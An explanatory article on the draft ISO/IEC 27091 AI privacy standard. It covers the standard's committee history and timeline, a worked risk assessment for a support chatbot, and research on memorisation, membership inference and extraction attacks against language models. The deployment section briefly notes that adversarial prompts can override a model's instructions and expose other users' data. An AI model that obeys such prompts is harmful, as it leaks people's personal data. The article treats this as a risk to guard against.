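# ISO/IEC 27091, the international guidance standard on privacy protection in artificial intelligence

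## What the standard is, who writes it and how far it has got

ISO/IEC 27091 is an international standard on protecting privacy in artificial intelligence. It was in its final draft stage according to the latest record found. Its full title is *Cybersecurity and Privacy — Artificial Intelligence — Privacy protection*, and its publishers are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). According to ISO's abstract, it helps organisations identify privacy risks throughout the life cycle of an AI system, evaluate the consequences and treat the risks. It is meant for companies, government bodies and non-profits of any size that develop or use AI, including, for example, a bank that buys a credit-scoring model.

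ISO registered the text as a Final Draft International Standard, the last draft before publication, on 13 July 2026. The date is from *ISO/IEC FDIS 27091*, a catalogue entry by ISS, the Serbian standards body. ISO and the national bodies sell the full draft, and the previous version cost 67 Swiss francs, so most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from the abstract, committee papers and one consultant's summary.

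### Personal data, and guidance without requirements

ISO's privacy standards use the term personally identifiable information, or PII, for data that someone can link to a person, which is close to "personal data" in European law. The person the data relates to is the PII principal, called the data subject in European law. A PII controller decides why and how to process the data, and a PII processor processes it on the controller's behalf. If a hospital hires a cloud company to train a diagnostic model on patient records, the patients are the principals, the hospital is the controller and the cloud company is the processor. If the cloud company also used the records to improve its own product, it would be a controller for that use, because it would be deciding the purpose. These terms come from ISO/IEC 29100, the privacy framework on which the newer standards build.

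ISO/IEC 27091 is a guidance standard, which means it makes recommendations but sets no requirements. ISO standards use "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements. Auditors can certify an organisation only against requirements, so a company that follows ISO/IEC 27091 can say so but will have no certificate to show a customer or a regulator. ISO/IEC 27701, from the same working group, can be certified against. It contains requirements for a privacy information management system, the policies, roles and controls by which an organisation looks after PII. SC 27 has a separate project, ISO/IEC 27706, on the requirements that auditors who certify against ISO/IEC 27701 must meet.

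### SC 27 and Working Group 5

ISO and IEC develop information technology standards through a joint committee, JTC 1, which divides its work among subcommittees. Subcommittee 27 (SC 27) covers information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection, and its best-known standard is ISO/IEC 27001, on managing information security. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) traces SC 27 to a working party of five national bodies in the early 1980s. By August 2026 SC 27 had 55 participating and 39 observing members, more than 2,000 registered experts and 257 publications. The members are national standards bodies, which appoint the experts who write the texts. The German body, DIN, provides the secretariat.

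ISO/IEC 27091 is a project of Working Group 5 (WG 5), on identity management and privacy technologies, which dates from 2006 and is convened by Kai Rannenberg. Privacy regulators have access to the work through organisations in liaison with SC 27. Among these, ISO lists the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the data protection authorities of the European Union, and the Global Privacy Assembly. JTC 1 also has a subcommittee for artificial intelligence, SC 42, but the privacy guidance went to the security and privacy specialists, with SC 42 as a partner.

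### From a study of AI to a privacy project

WG 5 took up the subject in October 2018, when it opened a twelve-month study of how AI might affect privacy. According to *Completed study periods and pwis*, a page on a wiki of the Internet Privacy Engineering Network (IPEN), the group extended the study twice, by six months each time. It used the first extension to examine a collection of AI use cases from SC 42 and the effect of AI on ISO/IEC 27701, and added security to the study in the second. The study ended in September 2020, after four reports.

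A preliminary work item followed, number 6089, "Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Security and Privacy". Committees use preliminary items to find out whether a subject is ripe for a standard, and this one turned out to hold three documents:

- The material on use cases became ISO/IEC TR 27563:2023, a technical report. It explains how to assess security and privacy in AI use cases, and IPEN's *ISO* notes that it covers the 132 cases in SC 42's collection.
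- The security strand moved to another preliminary item, number 7699, on security threats and failures in AI systems. That is the subject of ISO/IEC 27090, which Working Group 4 of SC 27 has developed.
- The privacy strand stayed in WG 5. In October 2022 SC 27 started a ballot on making it a full project, ISO/IEC 27091.

IPEN describes ISO/IEC 27090, on security, and ISO/IEC 27091, on privacy, as counterparts. But an attack that extracts personal data from a trained model is both a security failure and a privacy failure, so a reader dealing with one may well need both documents.

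The privacy part of the scope became narrower during drafting. The scope proposed in 2022 included helping organisations understand the effect of AI on "individual privacy and society at-large". It also covered how social and regulatory expectations influence how organisations use AI and where they refrain from using it. The present scope omits both. It also replaces "privacy concerns" with "privacy risks" and refers to identifying, evaluating and treating them, which is the ordinary language of risk management. The change came early, as Genorma's *ISO/IEC WD 27091.2*, a commercial catalogue entry for the second working draft, already had the present wording in March 2024. The available committee papers give no reason for it. One plausible reason is that an organisation can assess and treat a risk to the people in its data but has no comparable procedure for effects on society. With the narrower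 scope, some questions about AI and privacy, such as whether a lawful surveillance system ought to exist at all, may fall outside the document.

The outside summary comes from IsecT, a consultancy that runs the website ISO27001security. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27091*, AI systems can erode privacy by linking scattered personal information back to individuals or by inferring sensitive details about them. The draft's main content is reportedly in clauses 5 to 7, followed by annexes A and B, and clause 6 names attacks on trained models. The summary deserves some caution because its author says in a note of 6 December 2025, ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27091 AI privacy DIS* (2025), that the summary rests on "a brief skim-reading" and that a proper study might change the opinions in it. The author had concerns about the draft's "scope, focus and coverage" but found useful generic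 guidance in it for people who design and develop AI systems.

### The stages of an ISO standard, and the dates so far

After the preliminary item and a ballot on the new project, a standard goes through a fixed series of drafts. Experts in the working group write and comment on working drafts. A committee draft then goes to the subcommittee's national members, who seek consensus. Next, ISO's national members vote and comment on the Draft International Standard (DIS), a step that ISO calls the enquiry. The last vote is on the Final Draft International Standard (FDIS), which is published if it passes. Catalogues mark these stages with number codes, using the 20s for working drafts, the 30s for committee drafts, the 40s for the DIS, the 50s for the FDIS and the 60s for publication.

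According to ISO's *International Standards in process* (2025), a text passes each of the last two stages only if at least 75 per cent of the member bodies casting a vote approve it.

The ISO/IEC 27091 project began on 3 February 2023, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 27091* (2025). Lenora Zimmerman of the United States is the editor, with Byoung Moon Chin of South Korea and Antonio Kung of France as co-editors. Kung had helped lead the work since the 2018 study, and Zimmerman had joined for the second phase of the preliminary item. Comments on the second working draft closed on 25 March 2024.

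By then the schedule was slipping. The project had until 3 February 2025 to reach the DIS stage and until 3 February 2026, three years after it started, to publish. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27's *Resolutions 39th SC27 Plenary Apr 2024* (2024) lists target dates about three months past both limits. In October SC 27 granted nine more months. Resolution 2024/126 in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27's *Resolutions 40th SC27 Plenary Oct2024* (2024) gives the reason as "unforeseen circumstances, now resolved" that had affected the ability to drive the project forward. This is vague, but it differs from the reasons given for other extensions at the same meeting. A project on data provenance, for example, got nine months because consensus had taken longer than expected and the text needed more technical work. Nothing in the resolution on ISO/IEC 27091 suggests a dispute over its content.

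| Step | Target of April 2024 | Target of October 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee draft | 14 October 2024 | 1 March 2025 | No date found |
| DIS | 1 May 2025 | 3 November 2025 | Draft dated December 2025 |
| Publication | 1 May 2026 | 3 November 2026 | No record found by early December 2026 |

The project kept fairly close to the second plan. Voting on the DIS had opened by 6 December 2025, and DIN gave 25 February 2026 as the end of the enquiry. ISS's *ISO/IEC DIS 27091* shows the vote as closed on 26 February. ISO then listed the DIS as approved for registration as an FDIS, and registered it in July.

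It is unclear whether the final vote has taken place. The latest record found, a copy of the Serbian entry from 12 October 2026, still shows code 50.00, the registration of the FDIS, three months after that registration. The code for an open ballot is 50.20. A final vote takes about two months. The vote on ISO/IEC 29100, for instance, ran from 20 June to 15 August 2023, according to the cover of the draft (ISO/IEC, 2023). If the Serbian catalogue was up to date, voting on ISO/IEC 27091 could hardly have ended before early December, and the project would have missed its limit of 3 November. However, national catalogues can lag behind ISO, so the entry may have been out of date.

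The nearest comparison is its counterpart, ISO/IEC 27090, which ISO registered as an FDIS in March 2026 and published about seven months later, in October. The same interval would put publication of ISO/IEC 27091 at about February 2027, but this is an inference, not an announced date. ISO/IEC 27701 was a little faster at the end. Its final vote opened on 8 May 2025 (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC FDIS 27701*, 2025), and ISO published it five months later, on 14 October (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC 27701:2025*, 2025).

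Both standards also show that such forecasts can be wrong by many months. National members had finished voting on the committee draft of ISO/IEC 27090 by 21 March 2024, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC CD 27090*. In October 2024, SC 27 expected to publish the standard by 2 May 2025, but it took about seventeen months longer. ISO/IEC 27701 needed a nine-month extension in April 2024 because ISO's central secretariat had rejected the text that SC 27 submitted as an FDIS.

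### The dispute over a consumer privacy subcommittee

In 2024 it was also unclear whether SC 27 would remain responsible for privacy standards. A separate ISO committee had produced ISO 31700-1, a 2023 standard on privacy by design for consumer goods and services, and a proposal to give that work a permanent subcommittee within JTC 1 was under discussion.

In April 2024 SC 27 passed a resolution objecting to the proposed subcommittee. It argued that a new subcommittee would fragment the work, because privacy depends on technologies that SC 27 already covers, such as cryptography and identity management, and would place extra demands on the same experts. The United States, New Zealand and Ireland voted against the resolution, and Brazil and Finland abstained. In October SC 27 presented a longer list of complaints from WG 5. WG 5 complained that the JTC 1 group preparing the proposal had excluded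 the chairs of the existing subcommittees, and that the phrase "consumer privacy" could reduce privacy standards to the consumer's point of view. The most serious complaint for projects such as ISO/IEC 27091 was that the new subcommittee would itself decide which existing privacy projects to take over. SC 27 asked JTC 1 to reconsider. The United States and New Zealand again voted against, and Ireland abstained.

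SC 27 was protecting its own area of work, but the worry about experts had some basis. The lists of editors it approved at the same October meeting include Kung on six projects, one of them ISO/IEC 27091. The case for the new committee, made in ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 44 Business Plan 2025* (2025), was that technical committees seldom hear from consumers, whose expertise is difficult to bring into an often lengthy process.

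JTC 1 sided with the proposal at its November 2024 plenary and agreed to create SC 44, "Consumer protection in the field of privacy by design", subject to approval by the ISO and IEC management boards (ISO/IEC JTC 1, *2024 Nov JTC1 Plenary Highlights*, 2024). The boards approved it in January 2025. The chair of SC 44, Jan Schallaböck, also helps Rannenberg run WG 5, and the two subcommittees have a formal liaison, so they are less separate than the resolutions might suggest.

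In its September 2025 plan, SC 44 still mentioned a report in preparation on a possible transfer of projects. ISO/IEC 27091 has not been transferred, as it is absent from the list of SC 44's work that ISO/IEC JTC 1 published in October 2026. That list includes early work on AI agents for consumers and on privacy-enhancing technologies, so a second committee is now preparing advice on topics close to those of WG 5.

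## How privacy risks are analysed, and the standards this rests on

ISO/IEC 27091 builds on two other standards from SC 27. ISO/IEC 29100 provides the vocabulary and eleven privacy principles, and ISO/IEC 27701 provides a management system that an organisation can fit the AI guidance into.

The *WG 5 Roadmap* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 5, 2023) presents the working group's standards as a tree. ISO/IEC 29100 is the trunk, ISO/IEC 27701 comes above it as the management system, and controls, guidance and applications to particular areas branch out from there. Guidance on a single technology, such as ISO/IEC 27091, belongs among the outer branches. The roadmap also places the group's work on a range from "what to do" for managers to "how to do" for engineers.

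An invented example shows how the three standards could work together. A broadband company wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions, so it fine-tunes an existing language model, training it further on 100,000 tickets, the written records of past requests for help. In one ticket, a woman asks for more time to pay her bill because she is being treated for cancer.

### The eleven principles

ISO/IEC 29100 dates from 2011. The second edition, published in February 2024 (ISO, 2024), is only a minor revision, so the principles are older than today's language models. In April 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 asked for the standard to be made free again. The names in the table come from the final draft of the second edition, and the right-hand column applies the principles to the chatbot.

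| Principle | What it would mean for the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Consent and choice | Where the law leaves the choice to customers, they can refuse to let the company train on their tickets |
| Purpose legitimacy and specification | The company has a lawful purpose and states it before it starts |
| Collection limitation | It gathers only the tickets that this purpose calls for |
| Data minimization | It removes details the chatbot does not need, and few employees see the rest |
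| Use, retention and disclosure limitation | It does not put the tickets to other uses or keep them longer than necessary |
| Accuracy and quality | The tickets are correct, and so are the chatbot's statements about customers |
| Openness, transparency and notice | Customers can find out how the company uses their tickets |
| Individual participation and access | A customer can see her data and have mistakes corrected |
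| Accountability | A named person answers for the handling of the data |
| Information security | Outsiders and curious employees cannot get at the tickets or the model |
| Privacy compliance | The company checks that it is keeping to its own rules and to the law |

The principles of purpose, minimisation and accuracy are the hardest to meet in training. The customers wrote in to get a fault repaired or a bill explained, and training a chatbot is a different purpose. Offering an opt-out would not give the company the right to use the data, because an opt-out policy presumes that the controller already has that right, according to a note in ISO/IEC's definitions. New purposes can also arise after training, for example if the sales department discovers that the model can predict well which customers are about to leave.

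Data minimisation conflicts with a common way of improving a model, which is to train it on more, and more varied, examples. The conflict may be smaller than it looks. For example, a support chatbot can learn how to restart a router without data on the name or illness of the person who asked.

Accuracy is harder to ensure. A clerk can correct a wrong address in a customer database by editing one field, but a model has no such field, and it can produce a false statement about a customer even if every ticket was correct. Requests for correction or deletion are hard to fulfil for the same reason.

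### ISO/IEC 27701 as a separate standard

The first edition of ISO/IEC 27701, from 2019, was an extension to the security standard ISO/IEC 27001, so an organisation needed a certified security management system before it could seek a privacy certificate, according to CADE's *ISO updates global privacy standard ISO 27701*. Since October 2025 it can seek the privacy certificate directly, which CADE expects to help smaller and newer organisations. ISO's central secretariat, not WG 5, initiated the change, as the resolutions of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 give "Required by ISO/CS" as the reason for the new scope. The content changed less than the form, since *Updated version of ISO/IEC 27701 standard released*, a notice from the certification company DNV, describes the requirements and guidance as existing elements of the 2019 edition and the two main security standards.

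ISO/IEC 27701:2025 contains little about AI. Clauses 4 to 6.1 (ISO, 2025) require an organisation to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue for it, but they do not mention AI. ISMS.online's *How does ISO 27701:2025 apply to AI systems that process personal data?*, a vendor's guide, confirms that the standard has no controls specific to AI. The general controls still apply, because training a model on tickets processes PII. For instance, ISMS.online cites the control on documenting a purpose, which would cover training datasets and the model's inputs and outputs.

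### From a risk to a control

The draft of ISO/IEC 27091 reportedly follows the ordinary risk management process. According to ISO27001security, clause 5 outlines how to identify, analyse, evaluate and treat privacy risks. ISO/IEC 27701 sets out the same steps as requirements, so a company with a privacy information management system (PIMS) could add AI risks to its existing assessment.

The broadband company must first set its criteria, including how much risk it will accept. The standard does not prescribe a scale. Many organisations rate consequence and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. The company does the same and accepts any score up to 6.

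1. Identify: The company lists what could go wrong and names an owner for each risk. One entry is that the chatbot repeats the cancer patient's ticket to another customer.
2. Analyse: The company must assess the consequences for itself and for the PII principals, as well as the realistic likelihood. It rates the likelihood at 2. A single leak would cost the company a complaint and an apology, a consequence of 2, which makes 4. For the woman, whose employer may not know that she is ill, the consequence is 4, which makes 8.
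3. Evaluate: The company compares the scores with its limit. The risk to itself is acceptable but the risk to her is not, so it needs treatment.
4. Treat: The company deletes health details from the tickets before training. A leak would now reveal only a late payment, which it rates at 2, and the score for the woman falls to 4. The risk owner approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk.

These scores are rough, and a different team might well choose different ones. But if the company had counted only its own losses, it would have done nothing.

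An organisation would use ISO/IEC 27091 mainly at the fourth step of a PIMS. According to ISO, organisations can design their own controls or identify them "from any source". Sources could include ISO/IEC 27091 and ISO/IEC 29151, a set of controls for protecting PII, of which ISO (2026) has published a new edition. The organisation then compares the controls it has chosen with the list in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27701, to check that it has not overlooked a necessary one. It records the result in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls, the reasons for them, whether they are in place and why the organisation has left out any from Annex A.

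This could give the guidance some indirect force. If the company has adopted an output filter following guidance in ISO/IEC 27091 and listed it in the statement, an auditor working to ISO/IEC 27701 can ask to see the filter.

### The chatbot from design to retirement

Clause 7 of the draft covers privacy in the AI system life cycle. ISO27001security summarises it as "privacy engineering", the practice of building safeguards into a system. The summary does not list the stages or the measures for each, so the seven stages below and their measures are based on common practice, not taken from the draft.

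**Design.** The company may decide to train the chatbot on tickets simply because it has them. If the company's help pages would have worked as well, customers bear a risk for no benefit. The treatment is to build a small version from the help pages first and use tickets only for subjects it fails on.

**Data collection.** Tickets are free text, and people include details such as card numbers and the names of relatives. Deleting names is not enough. GovTech Singapore's *Measuring Privacy Risks*, a government guide, warns that someone can infer a sensitive attribute such as a health condition without knowing the person's name. If only one customer in a village has a business line and a baby, a contractor who prepares the data may recognise her. The company can exclude billing tickets, replace names and addresses, and search the rest for rare combinations of details, but it should still treat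 the result as PII. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, data is anonymous only if nobody can still identify the person, directly or indirectly, and the change is irreversible. Replacing a name with an alias is pseudonymisation, and others may still be able to work out who the person is.

**Training.** A model can memorise parts of its training data, so a stranger might later extract a sentence from the woman's ticket. Removing duplicate tickets reduces this risk, and differential privacy can set a mathematical limit on it. Kota (2026) points out in *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* that an opt-out can also miss a later training job. If a customer refuses in March, a later job may still use a February copy of the data that includes her tickets. The company should check the list of refusals at the start of every training job and record which tickets it used.

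Testing may cover only whether the chatbot gives good answers, in which case a customer would be the first to find a leak, probably of someone else's data. Kota argues that a system can pass a complete privacy checklist and still cross the boundary the checklist was meant to protect. In a VentureBeat survey that Kota cites, 42 per cent of respondents who test AI before release said their tests had missed failures, although this counts failures of every kind. The treatment is to test for misuse as well, for instance by logging in as one customer and trying to get another's address.

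**Deployment.** The chatbot becomes more dangerous when the company connects it to the customer database. GovTech Singapore's *Identifying Privacy Risks* describes how attackers can use adversarial prompts to make an application expose other users' data. Disclosing an address could endanger a woman hiding from a violent former partner. Instructing the model to keep addresses secret is weak protection, because an attacker's prompt may override the instruction. The database should return only the logged-in customer's record. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats limiting an agent's privileges outside the generative model as a main cybersecurity challenge.

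**Operation.** People tell chatbots intimate things, so a company that logs every conversation soon has a second collection of sensitive data, perhaps larger than the first. GovTech Singapore warns of misuse by insiders as well as breaches from outside. For example, an employee could look up a neighbour's debts. The company can delete logs after 30 days, remove personal details from any it keeps longer, and restrict who may read them. It also needs to repeat the risk assessment if it changes the model or gives the chatbot new tools.

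**Retirement.** When the company replaces the chatbot, a supplier may still hold copies of the tickets and the fine-tuned model. If the supplier fails or is sold, the woman's data could pass to a business she has never heard of. The contract should require the supplier to delete the model, the training data and the logs, and to confirm this in writing. The company has to agree these terms before it hands over any tickets, because it will have little leverage later.

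### Legal weight

Following ISO/IEC 27091 is voluntary and earns no certificate. A certificate for ISO/IEC 27701 covers how the company manages privacy, not the chatbot itself. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 27701:2025* (2025), the British edition, includes a notice that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations".

Following ISO/IEC 27091 also does not give a provider a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, the authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A standard has this effect only if the European Commission has requested it and published its reference in the EU's Official Journal. Nannini and colleagues list the drafts that, as of January 2026, European committees were preparing at the Commission's request, on subjects such as risk management, data quality and cybersecurity, and ISO/IEC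 27091 is not among them.

The law applies to the chatbot in any case. Nannini and colleagues write that a customer service agent is subject to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the transparency rules of the AI Act, and that it counts as high-risk under the Act if the company uses it in decisions on credit or insurance. The broadband company should therefore take legal advice before it lets the chatbot decide who may pay a bill late.

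A European supplement to ISO/IEC 27701, CEN/CENELEC's *prEN 17926*, may eventually matter more because GDPR certification applies to processing operations. Certifiers could use criteria based on the supplement to certify particular processing operations as well as the management system around them. The draft went to enquiry in May 2026, and publication is planned for July 2027.

### The complaint that the draft is too narrow

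IsecT's commentary on ISO27001security describes the risk-based approach as sensible but the scope as "rather academic and constrained". According to the commentary, the draft largely or completely leaves out whether it is appropriate to build or use an AI system at all. It also leaves out much of ordinary security management, such as handling incidents and keeping services running. In IsecT's view, the draft lacks adequate coverage of crimes that use AI, such as automated phishing, and of the gradual loss of control over personal information as companies and authorities collect more of it.

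The draft of ISO/IEC 27091 refers to ISO/IEC 27090 for wider security matters. According to ISO27001security's page on ISO/IEC 27090, that document covers at least a dozen threats and has an annex that maps attacks to the AI life cycle. Another related standard, ISO/IEC 27701, has requirements on policy, responsibilities, internal audit and corrective action. The stated scope of ISO/IEC 27091 is privacy risks in AI systems, and criminals who use AI to write phishing messages will not consult guidance on those risks.

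This answer is convincing on security management, though it means that a small company has to read several standards together. It is weaker on whether to build a system. A risk assessment can lead to a decision not to build, because dropping the project is one way to avoid a risk, and the principle of purpose legitimacy supports the same decision. But an organisation that starts the assessment after its managers have committed themselves to the chatbot will probably look for controls that let it go ahead. The critic is right that effects on society at large are outside the standard's scope, since the project to develop the standard dropped that subject early on. An organisation has to turn to other sources for this, such as ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on AI management systems, which includes an assessment of effects on individuals and societies.

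### Agents as a test of coverage

The Agent Privacy Risk Taxonomy, a newer list of risks, offers another check. MLCommons, an engineering consortium known for its AI benchmarks, published the first draft on 1 October 2026. It covers agents, which are AI systems that act for a user, for instance by reading email or making bookings. *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft sorts 25 risks into five domains and adds a six-stage method for tracing an incident from its trigger to the harm. MLCommons describes the risk as moving "from what a model knows to what it does", and warns that an agent can compromise privacy even when its direct responses are secure.

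Suppose the broadband company lets its chatbot book engineers. The woman mentions her treatment to explain why she can only be at home in the afternoon, and the chatbot copies this into the note for the engineer. Its reply to her is harmless, and no attacker is involved. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) describe such failures, in which an agent exposes data during routine use because it does not recognise how sensitive the data is or who will see it.

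ISO27001security names several threats from clause 6, such as membership inference, training data extraction and poisoning. Most are attacks, and most concern the model and its training data, so a company that worked only from those would probably miss the engineer's note. The reported controls would help if the company applied them widely enough. For example, a filter on everything the chatbot sends to other systems might catch the note, but a filter on only its replies would not.

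ISO/IEC 27091 could well cover agents in its clause on the life cycle or in the use case template in Annex B. The public summary mentions neither agents nor their tools, but it is short and rests on a quick reading. The text cannot have drawn on MLCommons' published list, because ISO registered the final draft in July, about eleven weeks before the list came out. A company could still use the list's 25 risks as a checklist when identifying its own, though MLCommons is still inviting comments on them and does not expect tests based on them until 2027.

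## How trained models reveal personal data, and what limits it

A trained model can reveal personal data even if nobody gets at the files it learned from. Clause 6 of the draft deals with this problem. According to ISO27001security, the threats it discusses include:

- membership inference, which means working out whether a given record was in the training data
- training data extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce text it learned from
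- model inversion, which means working backwards from a model's outputs to features of the people in its data
- poisoning, which means planting harmful records in the training data
- insider risk, which means misuse by people who already have access.

ISO/IEC 27090, the security standard, also covers poisoning, membership inference and inversion. But ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090* describes the standard as focusing on deliberate attacks that worry the system's owner and largely disregarding insiders and accidents. A privacy analysis starts from the PII principal. If a competitor steals a clinic's diagnostic model, the clinic loses a valuable asset, but its patients are harmed only if the model reveals facts about them. If the model repeats a patient's letter to an innocent user, a security team might not count it as an attack, because there is no attacker. The European standards body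 ETSI treats privacy as a component of AI security, but its *Securing Artificial Intelligence TC (SAI); Privacy aspects of AI/ML systems* (2024) also separates protecting a model for privacy from protecting it as intellectual property.

### Memorisation

A language model learns by adjusting its parameters, often billions of numbers, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in its training text. Most of what it learns is general, such as grammar, but it can also memorise particular training examples, meaning that it stores them in a form someone can recover.

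In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much a model can store by training small models on random strings. These strings contain no general pattern, so a model could predict them only by storing them. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that holds for larger models, one with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues estimated that one such model was trained on around 7 terabytes of text, nearly 2,000 times as much.

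A model therefore cannot memorise most of its data, and some records are more at risk than others. Repeated records are more exposed because each appearance shifts the parameters a little further towards them. Unusual records are also exposed, because the rest of the data does not help the model predict them. Thousands of other tickets make "please restart your router" easy to predict, but the model can correctly predict a rare surname next to a rare disease only by storing it.

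Repetition predicts leakage less well for single names. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned models on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries to write follow-up plans. The names appeared only in the input, not in the answers the models were trained to produce, but the models still revealed some of them. How often a name occurred explained less than 24 per cent of the variation in how often the researchers could extract it. They suspect that the surrounding text and the name's usefulness for the task matter more. Repeating a name across different letters also differs from repeating a whole letter, because the text around the name changes.

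### Membership inference as a game

Researchers define membership inference as a game. A referee tosses a coin to decide whether to train a model with or without a certain record. The attacker sees the record and the model and guesses whether the record was used in training. An attacker who learns nothing from the model is right half the time. A correct guess can cause harm. For example, if a clinic trained a model only on its HIV patients, learning that a person's record was used reveals that the person has HIV.

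The attacker's best method is a likelihood-ratio test, which compares two explanations of what the model does:

ratio = Pr(observed behaviour | record in) ÷ Pr(observed behaviour | record out)

The attacker guesses "in" if the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold. The observed behaviour is usually how well the model predicts the record. This reveals little on its own because any model predicts a cliché well, so the attacker trains reference models, some with the record and some without, to learn what to expect in each case. If the attacker knew both probabilities exactly, no other test would catch more members at the same rate of false alarms, but in practice the attacker can only estimate them.

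The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attacker correctly calls "in", and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly calls "in". Average accuracy can hide the people most at risk. Suppose an attacker faces 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, identifies 20 members with certainty and tosses a coin for everyone else. The average accuracy is 50.5 per cent, which is close to chance, even though the attacker has identified 20 people with certainty. The TPR at a very low FPR would show this. *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes an FPR of 0.1 per cent as one false alarm per 1,000 non-members.

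### How well the attacks work

Many papers also report the AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, gave the attacker resources that few real attackers have. They trained more than 4,000 reference models of up to 1 billion parameters and ran the likelihood-ratio attack. Under ordinary training conditions, the AUC stayed below 0.7. Training a model on the same data ten times raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797. The most exposed records tended to be longer and to contain rarer words.

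In October 2026, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reported a more controlled experiment. The researchers reran an official training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to include in the training data. The institute's own model, which had seen the same data except for the swapped passages, gave them an almost perfect reference that no real attacker would have.

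Even so, a document that the model had seen once was hard to identify. The AUC was 0.767, but the TPR at an FPR of 1 per cent was only 3.8 per cent. If 0.2 per cent of the documents under suspicion were members, more than 99 in 100 accusations would be false. Repetition changed the result sharply:

| Times the model saw the document | TPR at an FPR of 1 per cent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 14% |
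| 4 | 41% |
| 8 | 79% |

These figures cover only scientific papers, so the first differs from 3.8 per cent. They are also rough, because there were only about 100 pairs at each of the higher levels.

Other findings from the experiment are less reassuring. With a separate threshold for each type of text, the attack identified 52 per cent of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, against 5.5 per cent of scientific papers. Customer messages are probably more like these short, formulaic posts than like papers. Banaei and colleagues also found that 13 matched pairs were usually enough to show that the model had trained on a collection, even when the evidence for any single document was doubtful. A customer who has written dozens of tickets may therefore be easier to detect than one who has written only one. The evidence largely survived the later training that turned the model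 into a chatbot, with 89 per cent of the average effect remaining.

Attackers without a reference model do worse. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the best reached an average AUC of 0.68. *CheckMIABench* (2026) reports no attack significantly better than chance on Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Some earlier papers reported an AUC of about 0.8, but they often compared training texts from before a model's cut-off date with unseen texts from after it, so an attack could succeed by recognising newer text.

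Membership inference can still be a privacy risk. *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* reports attacks on models that fill in a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it word by word. The attacks identified 4 to 18 per cent of members at an FPR of 0.1 per cent. In the OLMo experiment, the basic test identified 0.19 per cent at the same rate. The two set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but they suggest that results for one kind of model are a poor guide to another.

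### Extraction, inversion and poisoning

An extraction attack recovers text from a model's training data. Researchers usually test for this by giving the model the start of a passage from that data and measuring how likely it is to continue the passage word for word.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models whose parameters anyone can download for memorised passages throughout 200 books. A 50-token passage counted as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1 per cent chance of producing it exactly. Most models had memorised little of most books. On average, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reproduced about 0.6 per cent of passages from the collection, but it had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. As a check, the researchers tested Llama models on books published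 after the models were trained, and extracted only copyright notices and popular quotations.

The Harry Potter result is weak evidence of how often models leak private records, because famous books appear all over the internet, unlike a hospital letter. But it does show that a low average can hide a serious leak for one person. A company could truthfully report that its model reproduces less than 1 per cent of its training data even if that fraction included one customer's whole file.

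Trained models can reveal personal data. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers sent 5,000 prompts containing no personal data to GPT-J-6B, an older open model. On average, the replies contained 374 different e-mail addresses that appear in its training data. The researchers had to check each address because models also generate made-up ones.

Some apparent leaks of personal data are only good guesses. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models for e-mail addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. The largest model completed 1.08 per cent of the addresses correctly, but mostly where the prompt already contained most of the answer, such as a name that also forms the address. Without such hints the rate fell almost to zero. Deleting a person's record from the training data would not prevent a correct guess, which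 may be just as unwelcome to that person as a leak.

Membership inference can also succeed on records that are very hard to extract. Of the 1,000 records that an attack by Hayes and colleagues rated most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. The easiest of them to extract would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success. A company that tests only for extraction could therefore miss people whose presence in the training data is detectable.

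In model inversion, an attacker tries to recover features rather than exact text. For example, the attacker can search for the image that a face-recognition model most confidently labels with a certain name. The result may be a blurred average, and it threatens privacy mainly if the label stands for one person or the feature is sensitive.

Poisoning is mainly an attack on the model's reliability, but planted records can make a model produce false statements about someone, which conflicts with the principle of accuracy. They can also make it reveal other people's records more readily.

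### The controls reported from clause 6

ISO27001security lists three groups of controls for these threats: limiting access, anonymisation and pseudonymisation, and input and output filtering. It calls the advice generic. The strengths and weaknesses below come from the research and from how the attacks work, not from the draft.
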